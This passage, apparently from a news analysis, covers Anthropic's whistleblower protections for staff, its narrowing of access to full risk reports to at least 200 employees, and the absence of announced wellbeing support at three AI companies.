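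The policy also gives staff some protection. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, Anthropic promises not to retaliate, and any agreement not to criticise the company must leave them free to raise safety concerns. In July, however, Anthropic narrowed access to its full risk reports. It had promised to share them with all staff who have regular clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, which could be under 4% of its workforce. Others get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic's reasons, its growth and the sensitivity of some information, are understandable, but fewer employees can now check whether its public account of the risks is complete.

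These protections help people speak up but do little for someone who is exhausted. None of the three companies appears to have announced extra counselling, leave or limits on working hours in response to the Financial Times story. They may offer such help privately, as many large employers do.
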